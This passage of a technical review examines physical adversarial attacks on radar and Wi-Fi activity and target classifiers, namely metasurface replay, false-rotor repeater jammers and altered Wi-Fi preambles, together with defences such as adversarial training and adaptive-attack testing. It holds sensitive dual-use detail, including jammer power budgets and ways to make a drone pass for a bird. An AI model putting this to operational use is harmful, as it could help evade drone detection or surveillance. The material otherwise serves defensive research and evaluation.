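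Several groups have built devices of this kind to deceive millimetre-wave radars. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a cheap tag that switches its reflection to create false targets in automotive radar, and a reflecting array that gives a false target any chosen distance and speed. Such a target appears as a single point on a map of distance and speed, whereas a micro-Doppler classifier needs a pattern that develops over time. A group at Rice University has come closer to producing such a pattern. According to the university's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance*, their device returns a made-up heartbeat to a millimetre-wave radar. It uses a programmable metasurface, a flat panel of many small, electronically controlled reflecting elements.

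### Imitating human movement over Wi-Fi

The most detailed measurements come from Wi-Fi sensing. A Wi-Fi receiver estimates how the room has altered the signal for each packet. Software can turn a series of these estimates into a spectrogram and classify people's movements, much as it would with data from a low-power radar whose transmitter and receiver are in different places.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RISiren*, attacked such systems with a 35 cm square panel of 256 elements. The panel alternated between directing its reflection towards the receiver and sending as little as possible in that direction. Switching the panel off instead would have left it reflecting like a mirror, with too little contrast between the two states. Repeating the cycle every 50 milliseconds produced the expected line at 20 Hz. To imitate walking, the team used a genetic algorithm to adjust the switching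 rate from one time slice to the next until the strongest frequency followed that of a real walker.

The signal reached ordinary receivers over the air, so the experiment ranks at the laboratory level on the scale of evidence. The researchers rebuilt five published recognition methods, from decision trees to a convolutional network, and made them output the chosen activity over 90% of the time on average. In one test the panel disguised falling, sitting down, standing up and stooping as walking, succeeding more than 95% of the time for each. The panel worked at up to 10 m. Its design did not depend on the classifier, so this is imitation rather than an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense.

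*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) compared two-state panel switching with a more careful replay. Both produced the intended Doppler pattern, but the switching left a rectangular wave in the raw signal that natural movement never causes.

For their own attack, they train a neural network to predict how each setting of a 256-element panel changes the received signal. Each element can reflect with or without a phase reversal, so there are 2²⁵⁶ settings, too many to try. They use a gradient search on the network to find a setting for each moment of a recorded movement, and the panel plays the settings back at the original rate. When the attacker could measure the channel directly, the result matched the original almost as closely as the laboratory equipment could reproduce it.

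A real attacker seldom has that access, so Kortz and colleagues also tested two weaker attackers. One rebuilds the victim's equipment in another room and trains the panel there. The other places an eavesdropping antenna in the victim's room, at the mirror image of the receiver's position. The victim's classifier, a small convolutional network, used Doppler spectrograms to distinguish clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It was right 92% of the time on genuine movements, compared with 20% for guessing.

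| Input to the classifier | Attacker with a replica | Attacker with an antenna in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's recordings of real movements | 46.7% | 90.7% |
| The same movements, replayed by the panel | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| The replay with its samples shuffled in time | 20.7% | 19.3% |

The shuffled replay is a good control because it contains the same signal strengths in the wrong order. It does no better than guessing, so the classifier must have responded to the movement. In the replica attack, most of the loss occurred before the panel was used, because the classifier recognised fewer than half of the attacker's own recordings.

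These rates are well below those of Jiang and colleagues, partly because the attacker had to reproduce all five activities. Walking may be unusually easy to imitate. Kortz and colleagues found that small replay errors act like noise across the whole Doppler range, which hides slow movements and pushes the classifier towards walking. Their data set is also small, with 30 recordings of each activity, and the replica attack's success rate varied by about 13 percentage points between splits of the data. Nobody moved in the room during the replay, whereas Jiang and colleagues tested the harder task of using a panel to hide a real movement.

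### How faithful the imitation is

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Metasurface-Assisted Sample Synthesis for Wi-Fi Human Sensing*, used a metasurface for the opposite purpose, to produce training data without asking people to perform the same movements hundreds of times. Their panel has 128 elements with continuously adjustable phase. This should avoid the harmonics of two-state switching, but the strength of the reflection also changes slightly with its phase. If ω is the desired phase and A(ω) the strength, the reflected signal is

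A(ω) · exp(jω) = Σₖ cₖ · exp(j(k + 1)ω)

where the cₖ are the Fourier coefficients of A. Only the term with k = 0 is wanted. When the researchers programmed a steady approach with a shift of 20 Hz, the spectrogram also showed lines at 40 and 60 Hz, and at −40 and −60 Hz. Imitating two movements at once produced further lines at sums and differences of their frequencies.

A classifier trained only on imitated movements recognised 68.8% of real movements across seven activities, and often confused approaching with departing. The false lines at negative frequencies probably contributed to these errors. Raising every spectrogram value more than 18 decibels below the peak to that threshold hid the false lines and increased accuracy to 91.8%. The 68.8% figure is more relevant to an attacker, because the filter is applied to the spectrogram during the victim's processing, which the attacker does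 not control. The same filter would be a poor choice for a drone classifier. The rotors return 15 to 20 decibels less than the body, spread over many lines, so the filter would also hide most of the real signature.

Better hardware may remove some of these faults. In *Metasurface-Enabled Superheterodyne Transmitter for Arbitrary-Order Modulation with Spatially Isotropic Symbol Distribution*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a 5.8 GHz panel whose elements change the strength of the reflection while holding its phase within 15°. They report spectrograms indistinguishable from the intended ones. A later paper on the design, *Metasurface-Enabled Superheterodyne Transmitter With Decoupled Harmonic-Free Signal Generation and Precoding* (2025), points out that the spectrogram from earlier panels depends on the direction from which the radar looks. A second receiver could therefore expose the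 deception, and an attacker who doesn't know where the radar is can't choose the right pattern. The new panel sends the same signal in every direction, and an inverse STFT converts the desired spectrogram into that signal. The evidence is the match between spectrograms, and no classifier was tested.

These results all concern people a few metres away. In the Wi-Fi experiments, the panel stood near the transmitter or receiver, and its influence fell with distance from both. If a panel were mounted on a drone or vehicle, its echo would keep the same strength relative to the target's as range increased, as a fixed reflector's does, so a surveillance radar's long range would not in itself prevent the panel from working. The panel would still have to face the radar and cover its frequency band.

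### False echoes with artificial moving parts

A repeater jammer can create a false rotor by changing the phase of each copy from pulse to pulse. For a false scattering centre at distance R, the phase on the pulse at time t is

φ(t) = −4πR(t)/λ

If R follows a point on a turning blade, the copy traces the same curve in the spectrogram as a real blade. The jammer adds more copies for other points on the blade and for the other blades. It needs to set each copy's phase only once per pulse, because the radar measures phase only once per pulse.

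Ilioudis, Clemente and Soraghan (2019), in *Understanding the potential of Self-Protection Jamming on board of miniature UAVs*, simulated a jammer of this kind small enough for a quadcopter. They based the radar on a commercial L-band drone detector that sends 7,200 pulses a second with a bandwidth of 3 MHz. This bandwidth makes each range cell 50 m deep, so one cell contains the whole drone. Timing errors, which are a problem for attacks on range profiles, hardly matter here because a delay of 100 nanoseconds moves the false echo by less than a third of a cell.

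The jammer also needs very little power. The radar could detect the drone, which has a cross-section of 0.01 m², at up to 4.8 km. At that distance, the jammer needs only about half a microwatt to match the drone's whole echo, and at 1 km it needs about 13 microwatts. The drone could detect the radar at 5.4 km, so it would have some 500 m of flight to prepare before the radar could detect it.

The simulation mainly tested how accurate the false rotor has to be. The researchers compared a detailed blade model made of small triangular surfaces with a simple formula for a rotating blade. At 10 GHz, with 284,000 pulses a second, the formula gave a symmetrical pattern and the detailed model did not. With the L-band radar, the two patterns looked very similar, and the remaining differences in brightness were no larger than those caused by changing the blades' starting position. A jammer could therefore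 imitate a drone against the L-band radar using only the number, length and speed of the drone's blades. The researchers compared the patterns by eye, and the simulation included no classifier.

Imitating a drone is useful for creating decoys, but the operator of a real drone usually wants it to pass for a bird. That requires removing the lines produced by the real rotors, and a signal that cancels them has to follow the blades very closely. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a blade tip moving at 75 m/s takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel the 7.5 mm that reverses the phase of its echo. At L-band the jammer would have almost a millisecond, but it would still need to know the angle of every blade as well as its speed. Ilioudis and colleagues mention the alternative of covering the whole signature with a stronger signal. The result would not resemble a bird either, and how a classifier would label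 it is an open question.

The published work on ground vehicles has the same gap, with no sign that its false echoes have been tested on a classifier. *Deception jamming method based on micro-Doppler effect for vehicle target* (2016) proposes a false vehicle echo for use against a continuous-wave ground surveillance radar. Earlier methods reproduced only the motion of the vehicle as a whole, so a radar that checks for wheels or tracks could reject their false targets. The new echo adds the motion of wheels and tracks, and the evidence for it is a simulation. Ilioudis and colleagues cite two further papers on deceptive jamming for tracked vehicles, which also report simulations and compare the results with jamming that lacks micro-motion. These false echoes are designed to resemble real ones, so a good one should also mislead an accurate classifier, but nobody seems to have measured how close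 the resemblance has to be.

### Control of the illuminating signal

A passive radar has no transmitter and instead uses the echoes of signals that others send, such as television or Wi-Fi. The transmitter's owner can therefore alter the signal to mislead the radar, and might do so to protect family or customers from being watched. In *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, Loupa, Argyriou and Liu simulate a Wi-Fi transmitter that disguises the movements of everyone nearby.

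Wi-Fi divides each frame of data among many closely spaced frequencies, called subcarriers. The transmitter multiplies subcarrier k in frame m by

exp(j2πf_a·mT) · exp(−j2πf_k·R_a/c)

where T is the time between frames, f_k the frequency of the subcarrier, f_a a false Doppler shift and R_a a false distance. The receiver expects each frame to begin with a standard preamble and divides the received signal by it. Whatever remains should be the effect of the surroundings. But the transmitter has altered the preamble too, so an echo with Doppler shift f_D and path length R now appears at f_D + f_a and R + R_a. With a bandwidth of 20 MHz the receiver can separate distances only to about 7.5 m, so it adds up all the subcarriers and computes a spectrogram from the sequence of frames. Ordinary Wi-Fi users notice nothing, according to the researchers' earlier tests, because the change is constant within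 a symbol.

The constant variant keeps the false shift at 100 Hz and the false distance at 50 m. The random variant draws a new shift between 50 and 200 Hz and a new distance between 10 and 200 m for each frame. With the formula as written, the possible phases span a full cycle after about 7 milliseconds. From then on, the phase jumps almost at random from frame to frame, which spreads the echo over the whole Doppler range.

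The simulated scenes last five seconds and contain one or two people, on foot or on bicycles, in an area of 20 by 40 m. A convolutional network with five convolutional layers learned to classify the unaltered spectrograms. The results were:

| Scene | Scenes in the attack test | Correct without attack | Correct, constant variant | Correct, random variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 2,000 | 76% | 22% | 0.5% |
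| One cyclist | 2,000 | 98% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two pedestrians | 1,000 | 87.5% | 7% | 12% |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 2,000 | 90% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Two cyclists | 1,000 | 91% | 65% | 36% |
| Average of the five classes | | 88.5% | 22.2% | 12.7% |
| All scenes together | 8,000 | | 18.8% | 9.9% |

According to the abstract, the attack reduces accuracy to less than 10%. This is the accuracy across all scenes together, where the network was right in 790 of 8,000 cases. The 88.5% baseline, however, is the average of the five classes' accuracies, and the comparable figure under attack is 12.7%. Both figures under attack are below the 20% that guessing would average.

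The full matrix shows that, under the constant variant, the network tended to answer "two cyclists" whatever the scene contained. It gave that label to 65% of scenes with two cyclists, 65% of lone pedestrians and 73% of lone cyclists, so the 65% for two cyclists is not a sign of partial resistance. Under the random variant, the label also had little connection to the scene, and the network never answered "one cyclist".

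The researchers chose the attack's values by hand, without fitting them to the classifier, and tested them on a network that had never seen an altered spectrogram. The result shows how badly a network can fail on unfamiliar input, but it is weaker evidence of how well one would resist a small, optimised change. The constant variant moves the whole pattern up by 100 Hz and does little to its shape over time. A receiver that measured the offset and shifted the spectrogram back would probably recover much of the accuracy.

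Even the random variant depends on the receiver assuming that the preamble was sent unaltered. Many passive radars point a second antenna at the transmitter and compare the echoes with the transmitted signal. The false shift and distance would then be in both signals, and the comparison would cancel them. The simulated receiver has no such reference signal, which is realistic for a single cheap Wi-Fi device but not for a purpose-built passive radar.

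In *Obfuscation of Human Micro-Doppler Signatures in Passive Wireless RADAR* (2023), Argyriou smears the spectrogram by mixing a frequency-modulated signal with the transmitted data. In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (2024), Li, Xu and colleagues alter the packets themselves and describe their method as the first physical attack on deep-learning-based Wi-Fi sensing.

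None of these methods works on a radar that sends its own pulses. Such a radar compares the echo with a stored copy of the signal it generated, and the attacker has no access to the signal or the copy before the pulse leaves the antenna. The attacker could intercept the pulse and send back an altered version, but the radar would still receive the target's unaltered echo as well. A Wi-Fi owner, by contrast, can change every echo in the room at once.

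## How robust the classifiers are and what defences achieve

Undefended networks have almost no resistance to an attacker who knows their parameters and can edit their input. When Czerkawski and colleagues ran PGD against two convolutional networks trained to recognise indoor activities, the accuracy of both fell from nearly 90% to zero. Defences can restore part of the lost accuracy, but how much depends on whether the attacker accounts for the defence. Nearly all the measurements concern edited inputs, so they describe only the classifier, not the tracker, cameras and operators around it.

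### Training on perturbed examples

Adversarial training gives the network perturbed examples together with their correct labels. The designer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made it as high as possible:

min_θ E [ max J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the network, and the inner maximum is over all perturbations within the budget. Each training step perturbs a batch of recordings to attack the current network, then updates the network to classify the perturbed recordings correctly. With a 20-step PGD attack, each update takes about 21 gradient computations instead of one.

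Czerkawski and colleagues trained a larger and a smaller network in four ways each. They used half of the recordings for training and a quarter, about 438, for testing. PGD attacks could change each input value by up to 0.1. In a separate test, the researchers shifted each recording by up to 20 time steps (80 or 160 milliseconds, depending on the step length) and kept the most harmful shift.

| Network | Training | Unaltered recordings | Under PGD | Worst time shift |
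|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Ordinary | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| Larger | PGD examples | 79% | 20% | 58% |
| Larger | Time-shifted examples | 91% | 4% | 84% |
| Larger | Both | 90% | 32% | 81% |
| Smaller | Ordinary | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| Smaller | PGD examples | 84% | 40% | 78% |
| Smaller | Time-shifted examples | 78% | 0% | 70% |
| Smaller | Both | 84% | 35% | 74% |

Adversarial training alone raised the two networks' accuracy under attack to 20% and 40%, but lowered their accuracy on unaltered recordings by seven and five points. It also made the larger network much more sensitive to time shifts. Adding time-shifted examples to the training removed that side effect and gave the larger network the best overall balance. Guessing among six activities would be right 17% of the time, so even 40% is poor for a classifier in use. The test also favoured the defence, because the networks faced the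 same kind of attack they had trained on. A stronger attack, with more steps or several random starts, could only lower the figures. The small training set is probably part of the problem, since 876 recordings are very few for teaching a network to label slightly altered versions of each one correctly.

The defended networks did much better against perturbations computed on a different network than against white-box attacks. When the attacker used a version of the smaller network as a surrogate, the larger network was right 69% to 86% of the time after both kinds of defensive training, compared with 24% to 50% after ordinary training. When the larger network was the surrogate, the smaller one was right 64% to 81% of the time, compared with 25% to 80% after ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore protects better against an attacker who lacks the classifier than the white-box results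 suggest.

Such an attacker can still improve their chances by adversarially training the surrogate if they suspect that the target was trained that way. Perturbations from an ordinary surrogate left the larger network, trained both ways, at 86% accuracy, but those from an adversarially trained surrogate reduced it to 69%. All these networks were trained on the same recordings, as in the gait tests of Yang and Yang, so an attacker with different data would probably do worse.

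When Czerkawski and colleagues shifted recordings along the Doppler axis, away from zero velocity, both networks became very confident that a person picking up an object was walking. The networks had learned to recognise walking largely by its average speed, so they might also fail to recognise somebody walking on a treadmill. An attacker might be able to exploit this without gradients by adding a constant false Doppler shift.

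Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of perturbation used in training. Peng and colleagues found that one radar-image classifier trained on PGD perturbations could not withstand their added scattering centres, but that training on scattering centres did work. PGD with a per-pixel limit makes many faint changes to an image, whereas a reflector adds a few bright ones. For a radar in service, training on simulated reflectors, delayed copies of the pulse and false rotor lines would make more sense than training on PGD alone.

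Goodwin and colleagues perturbed the simulated echoes of cones, cylinders and two other shapes during training. This raised the smallest image change that altered the label from 2.01% of the image's L2 norm to 2.13%, but lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.1%. Adding a loss term that draws together the internal representations of targets with the same shape and a similar size and orientation raised the smallest change to 2.24% and accuracy to 88.9%. The total increase in the smallest change, 0.23 percentage points, is less than the reported spread of 0.26. The test may have understated the benefit, because it perturbed the finished image rather than the echoes.

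### The cadence-velocity diagram

Changing the input had a larger effect than changing the training. Czerkawski and colleagues gave the same two networks cadence-velocity diagrams (CVDs). With ordinary training, the larger network reached 58% accuracy under PGD and the smaller one 27%. Adversarial training raised these figures to 81% and 80%, six or seven points below the accuracy on unaltered recordings. Perturbations generated on the other network left accuracy between 77% and 86% in every combination, and time shifts lowered accuracy by at most four points.

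Without timing information, a network can't rely on a feature at one particular moment, which is a good reason to expect some improvement. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper gives a limit of 0.1 for the original input but no separate limit for the diagram.

The scaling of the Fourier transform could greatly affect the attack's relative strength. The usual transform over 128 columns increases the root-mean-square value by a factor of √128, or 11.3. If PGD changed the resulting diagram by up to 0.1, the perturbation would be about 11 times smaller relative to the input than in the first experiment. If the software divided the transform by 128, it would be about 11 times larger. The attack was evidently not negligible, since it lowered the smaller network's accuracy by 58 points.

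A comparable test would leave the attacker where they were in the first experiment and include the transform in the optimisation:

max J( f(|F(z + δ)|), y ),  with |δᵢ| ≤ 0.1

Here z is the complex STFT and F the second Fourier transform. Both the transform and the magnitude have usable gradients, so PGD can work through them, but Czerkawski and colleagues do not say whether theirs did. A perturbation computed without those gradients might lose its effect in the transform, and the network would then look robust only because the attack targeted the wrong input. Plotting accuracy against the power of the change in z for both kinds of network would settle whether the robustness is real.

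The diagram would help a physical attacker in one respect. It barely changes when the echo and the added signal move together along the time axis, so the attacker would no longer need to know when the radar's recording window opens.

### Noise and deliberate attack

A radar classifier has to cope with noise, lost data and unfamiliar movements every day, and designers often call a network robust when it does. The measure differs from the one an attacker cares about. Zhou, Yu and colleagues, in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, distinguish average performance over a set of natural corruptions from worst-case performance under small additive changes. In symbols, with c for a corruption, the two are

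average: E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

worst case: P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

The linear range-profile classifier can be much more robust to random changes than to adversarial ones. If it gives a Yak-42 profile a score of 0.2, random changes of 0.1 in each of the 256 cells typically move the score by only 0.16, even though they have 2.56 times the energy of the whole profile. They flip the label in about 11% of cases, ignoring the constraint that cell values cannot fall below zero. An adversarial perturbation with 1.6% of the profile's energy flips it every time.

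Czerkawski and colleagues trained their networks with Gaussian noise as strong as the signal, but projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks still reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to zero. Training on time-shifted recordings raised the larger network's accuracy under shifts to 84% but left it at 4% under PGD.

Zhou and colleagues tested only natural corruptions. They applied nine kinds to spectrograms, including added noise, missing frames, stretched time and lower frequency resolution, each at several strengths. They used two data sets, one of the same six indoor activities performed by 20 volunteers, and one of three swimming styles, floating and struggling, recorded by a 77 GHz radar. To calculate their main score, they add up a network's errors over all strengths of each corruption, divide the sum by the errors of an ordinary ResNet-18, and average the nine ratios. A score below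 1 is an improvement on the ResNet-18.

| Change to ResNet-18 | Accuracy indoors | Corruption score indoors | Accuracy in water | Corruption score in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 1.00 | 88.7% | 1.00 |
| CVD input | 93.5% | 1.30 | 78.5% | 1.71 |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% | 0.73 | 87.2% | 0.78 |
| Warping and masking of training data | 95.8% | 0.70 | 90.9% | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training with two kinds of altered data | 93.8% | 0.79 | 88.4% | 0.68 |

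Adversarial training cut errors under corruption by about a quarter but lowered scores on clean data by one to one and a half points. Warping and masking the training spectrograms did slightly better, with no loss on clean data. These results favour the second method, but they are not evidence that it would stop an attacker.

The CVD did badly here, although it had worked well against PGD. On the swimming data, stretching or compressing time produced 3.3 times as many errors as in the baseline. Zhou and colleagues explain that their short excerpts often contain incomplete strokes, which a transform along the time axis represents poorly. Their transform may also have differed from that of Czerkawski and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues describe theirs as reversible, which would require keeping the phase, and a CVD that keeps the phase loses the insensitivity to timing that made Czerkawski's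 version attractive. The CVD is therefore promising for complete recordings of repetitive movement but doubtful for continuous monitoring.

Maps of the input regions that influenced each decision showed that ResNet-18 often relied on the background, and that it recognised floating partly by how much of the spectrogram was empty. The echo is weak in those regions, so a small added signal could alter them. Accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal this reliance. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler* (2026) observes that most tests of activity recognition use the same radar, room and viewing geometry for training and testing, and often the same people.

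### A three-part defence for range profiles

Defences for range profiles have received far less attention than defences for images. Gao and colleagues list nine defences in their 2023 review, and all nine use images. The review groups them by whether they act on the input, the training or the output. Cleaning the input is simple but can reduce accuracy on genuine data. Changing the training works well against known attacks but takes a long time. Checking the output leaves the network unchanged but cannot recognise anything by itself.

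*A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* (2023) adds an N-pair loss to adversarial training. This contrastive loss, like the one Sun and colleagues use against jamming, compares each profile with several other targets at once. It is meant to smooth the decision boundary, so that there are fewer places where a small perturbation changes the label. The abstract reports a better defence than ordinary adversarial training but gives no figures.

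The 2026 defence by Shen and colleagues combines all three levels. It applies fast adversarial training to a lightweight convolutional classifier, usually with one gradient step per example instead of many. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to recover the original from a disturbed input, cleans each profile before classification. Finally, an anomaly detector checks for results that do not fit the pattern of genuine profiles.

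This combination reduced the success rate of FGSM, PGD and transferred perturbations to 9.2% on measured profiles of three air targets. Accuracy on unaltered profiles fell by 2.1 percentage points, and classification took less than 20% longer. Both changes are small enough for a working radar. The abstract omits three details needed to interpret the 9.2% as a measure of security.

An attack success rate means little without the perturbation budget. It also depends on how the researchers count rejected profiles. Suppose the network mislabels 92 of 1,000 attacked profiles and a detector rejects another 400. The attack success rate could still be 9.2%, but the radar has failed to identify the target 492 times, which may be all the attacker wants.

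The third is how the three attacks combine. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends trying many attacks on each input and counting the classifier as fooled if any of them works. If each of three attacks fooled 9.2% of the profiles, the combined rate could range from 9.2%, if they all fooled the same profiles, to 27.6%, if no two fooled the same one.

### Attacks designed for the whole defence

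The most important question about any such result is whether the attacker knew about the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the designer has completely specified the defence, by an adversary who uses that knowledge and obeys only the limits of the threat model. For a defence like that of Shen and colleagues, the attacker would look for

max J( f(D(x + δ)), y ) − λ · A(x + δ),  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

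D is the autoencoder, A is the anomaly score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to passing the detector. A standard PGD attack on the classifier f leaves out both D and A, and the cleaning step may remove much of its perturbation.

Suppose the linear classifier's 256 weights all have size 0.1, with random signs, and a cleaning step replaces each range cell with the average of itself and its two neighbours. With ε = 0.01, the original attack lowers the score by 0.256 without averaging but by only about 0.085 with it, because neighbouring changes partly cancel. An attacker who knows about the averaging can choose the sign of each change from the average of three neighbouring weights and lower the score by about 0.128, half the original effect. If a cleaned profile has a score of 0.1, the first attack fails and the second succeeds with the same perturbation budget. The averaging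 makes the attack harder, but testing with the first attack alone would make the defence look much stronger than it is.

Experience with photographs suggests that this happens often. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detection methods, testing each against up to three kinds of attacker. The first is unaware of the detector. The second has full access to it and designs a loss that fools the classifier and the detector together. The third knows the classifier but not the detector, and is worth testing only if the first fails and the second succeeds.

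By 2020 most designers knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, but many did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked against all 13. Each attack had to be tuned to the particular defence, and they conclude that the process cannot be automated.

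A defender can check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the perturbation budget. If an attack cannot find it, the attack's failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness. For defences with a detector, the paper adds an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first test but should struggle with the second.

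The abstract of Shen and colleagues lists standard attacks and does not mention an adaptive one. If they used none, the 9.2% applies to an opponent who does not know the radar's defence. That is realistic in many military settings, where designs are secret. But a design can leak after years of service, and the defence's success rate would then be unknown. The same reservation applies to networks trained to work despite jamming, such as that of Sun and colleagues, whose jammer did not adapt to the network.

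### A vote over repeated looks

A surveillance radar seldom has to decide from one measurement. If it classifies a target nine times and takes the majority, and an attack fools each look independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

P = Σₖ C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ,  for k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k looks out of nine. The results for this and a longer vote are:

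| Chance of fooling one look | Nine independent looks | 25 independent looks | Any number of fully correlated looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.6 |

Voting amplifies whichever side has the advantage on a single look. It protects a fairly robust classifier and makes a weak one worse. If all the looks fail together, it changes nothing. In between, suppose that half the time all nine looks share the same fate and half the time they are independent. An attack with p = 0.4 then wins 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 33% of the votes. (With more than two labels, the wrong looks also have to agree sufficiently with one another.)

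How correlated the errors are depends on the attack. A perturbation fitted to the exact interference pattern of a turning aircraft stops matching within a fraction of a second, so it would rarely carry over between looks a second apart. But near nose-on, a reflector on the centreline stays in the same range cell over several degrees of turn, so nine looks in eight seconds would probably all contain its peak in the same place. Expectation over transformation makes the errors more correlated because the attacker chooses changes that work at many angles. Voting should therefore stop fragile perturbations, which are also the least likely to survive in a real echo, but help less against a well-designed physical change.

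A vote among several classifiers has the same limitation. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) notes that members of an ensemble usually make partly correlated errors, which reduces the benefit of combining them. Attackers can also compute one perturbation against several models at once, and such perturbations transfer better to other models.

A network can combine the looks itself instead of voting. Brient and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on sequences of profiles from the same ship. On the more evenly covered set of 93 ships, accuracy rose from about 74% with a single profile to 80% with a sequence, and to between 87% and 90% when the networks also received aspect angles estimated from the track. Their sequences used non-consecutive profiles, so the looks varied more than they would on a real voyage. *Multi-frame radar HRRP target recognition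 using MFA-Net* (Song and Wang, 2025) combines consecutive profiles with a network that learns how far scattering centres migrate between them, and reports over three per cent better recognition than earlier methods. Neither paper tests adversarial attacks, but the gains show that the looks contain complementary information about the target, which an attack would have to falsify consistently.

Some systems don't use majority voting. Ahmad and colleagues tested one such experimental drone classifier in 25 trials, with about four hours of recordings and over 55,000 tracks. It updated every 0.27 seconds and labelled drones correctly in 83% of updates. It had a 98% chance of labelling a tracked drone correctly at least once, with an average delay of 9 seconds.

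If a single positive result raises the alarm, a drone can pass for a bird only by fooling the classifier on every update, about 222 times a minute. With a 99% success rate on each update and independent errors, it would escape detection for the whole minute only 11% of the time. In practice the errors are far from independent, because the classifier in this test averages its output over time. The single-positive rule also makes it easier to cause false alarms deliberately, since a decoy needs to succeed only once. Even without an adversary, the test produced 3.4 false alarms an hour. An operator could require five positives in a row instead, but the same drone would then escape almost every time.

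### Tracks, other sensors and people

Changing the fine structure of a target's echo leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. The drone classifier of Ahmad and colleagues also uses speed, acceleration, height, the curvature of the path and the strength of the echo. Even if a drone's rotor lines vanish from the echo, over a longer period it may still fly in straight legs between waypoints, a pattern that no bird would follow. These features are weaker evidence than the micro-Doppler signature, because the speeds and heights of birds and drones overlap. Long-term patterns also take time to appear, which leaves controllers less time to act. If a drone is flying towards an airport's approach path at 15 m/s and the system recognises it 1.8 km away, they have two minutes.

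The track could also be used to check whether the length of a range profile fits the predicted class at the target's estimated angle. If a classifier labels a nose-on aircraft a 36 m Yak-42 but the echo fills only the 63 cells expected of an An-26, the label and the echo don't match. The check is less precise at other angles. A ship of 100 m by 15 m at 60° has an expected length of 63 m, but in the worst tenth of the track segments that Brient and colleagues examined, the angle estimate was off by 11° to 12°. With an error of 12°, the expected length could be anywhere between 45 and 78 m. The check would catch attacks that change many cells slightly, and an attacker could pass it only by adding or hiding echoes at the ends of the target.

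Using several radars makes a fixed modification to the target less reliable, because each radar sees it from a different angle. Seen from 60° off the nose, a centreline reflector 15 m ahead of the aircraft's reference point appears only 7.5 m ahead of it, 20 range cells from its nose-on position. A repeater would need a suitable signal for each radar. If an attack fools each of two radars independently with probability 0.4, it fools both only 16% of the time. In another 48% of cases the radars disagree, so the system needs a rule for resolving conflicts. Ahmad and colleagues describe radar networks as an active research area in which synchronisation and data fusion are still unsolved. Published attacks on range-profile and micro-Doppler classifiers appear to have targeted only one radar at a time.

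Cameras provide more independent evidence, but only if the system points them at the right targets. In a common arrangement, the radar finds a suspicious target and directs a high-resolution camera to confirm it. The camera can then correct the label if the radar has mistaken a bird for a drone. But if an attack makes the radar label a drone as a bird, the radar doesn't direct the camera to it. To catch that error, the system would have to inspect some of the targets it considers harmless, and it tracks thousands of them an hour.

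Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how combining sensors within a network affects robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) compared camera-only networks with networks that combined a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The combined networks were more robust to attacks on a single sensor. But adversarial training on one sensor's data made them more vulnerable to attacks on the other sensor, and often to attacks on the same one. Adversarial training on both sensors' data helped only slightly.

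*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar fusion methods and concluded that fusion alone does not make a system robust. Attacks on the radar data did less harm than attacks on the camera, partly because the systems filter radar detections, match them with other data and give unreliable ones less weight, and partly because they depend mostly on the camera. Because of that dependence, the result would not carry over to a surveillance system that relies on radar.

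Different sensors do not necessarily fail independently, either. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and colleagues fooled a camera and lidar together with 3D-printed objects, and a 2024 study by Li and colleagues used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. Those objects stood near a car, and it would be much harder to deceive a camera in the same way when disguising an aircraft several kilometres away. However, cloud or darkness might prevent the camera from seeing the aircraft anyway. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only radar works at long range at all hours and in all weather.

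A system can also return "unknown" unless one label has a probability of at least 90%, so that an attacker has to do more than cross the decision boundary. With two labels, 90% corresponds to a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the scores. If the classifier starts out 90% certain of the right label, reaching a tie takes a change of 2.2 in that difference, and reaching 90% certainty in the wrong label takes 4.4. In a linear classifier, the threshold therefore doubles the required perturbation and quadruples its energy. This makes attacks harder but does not prevent them, and it does not help against an attacker who only needs the system to return "unknown".

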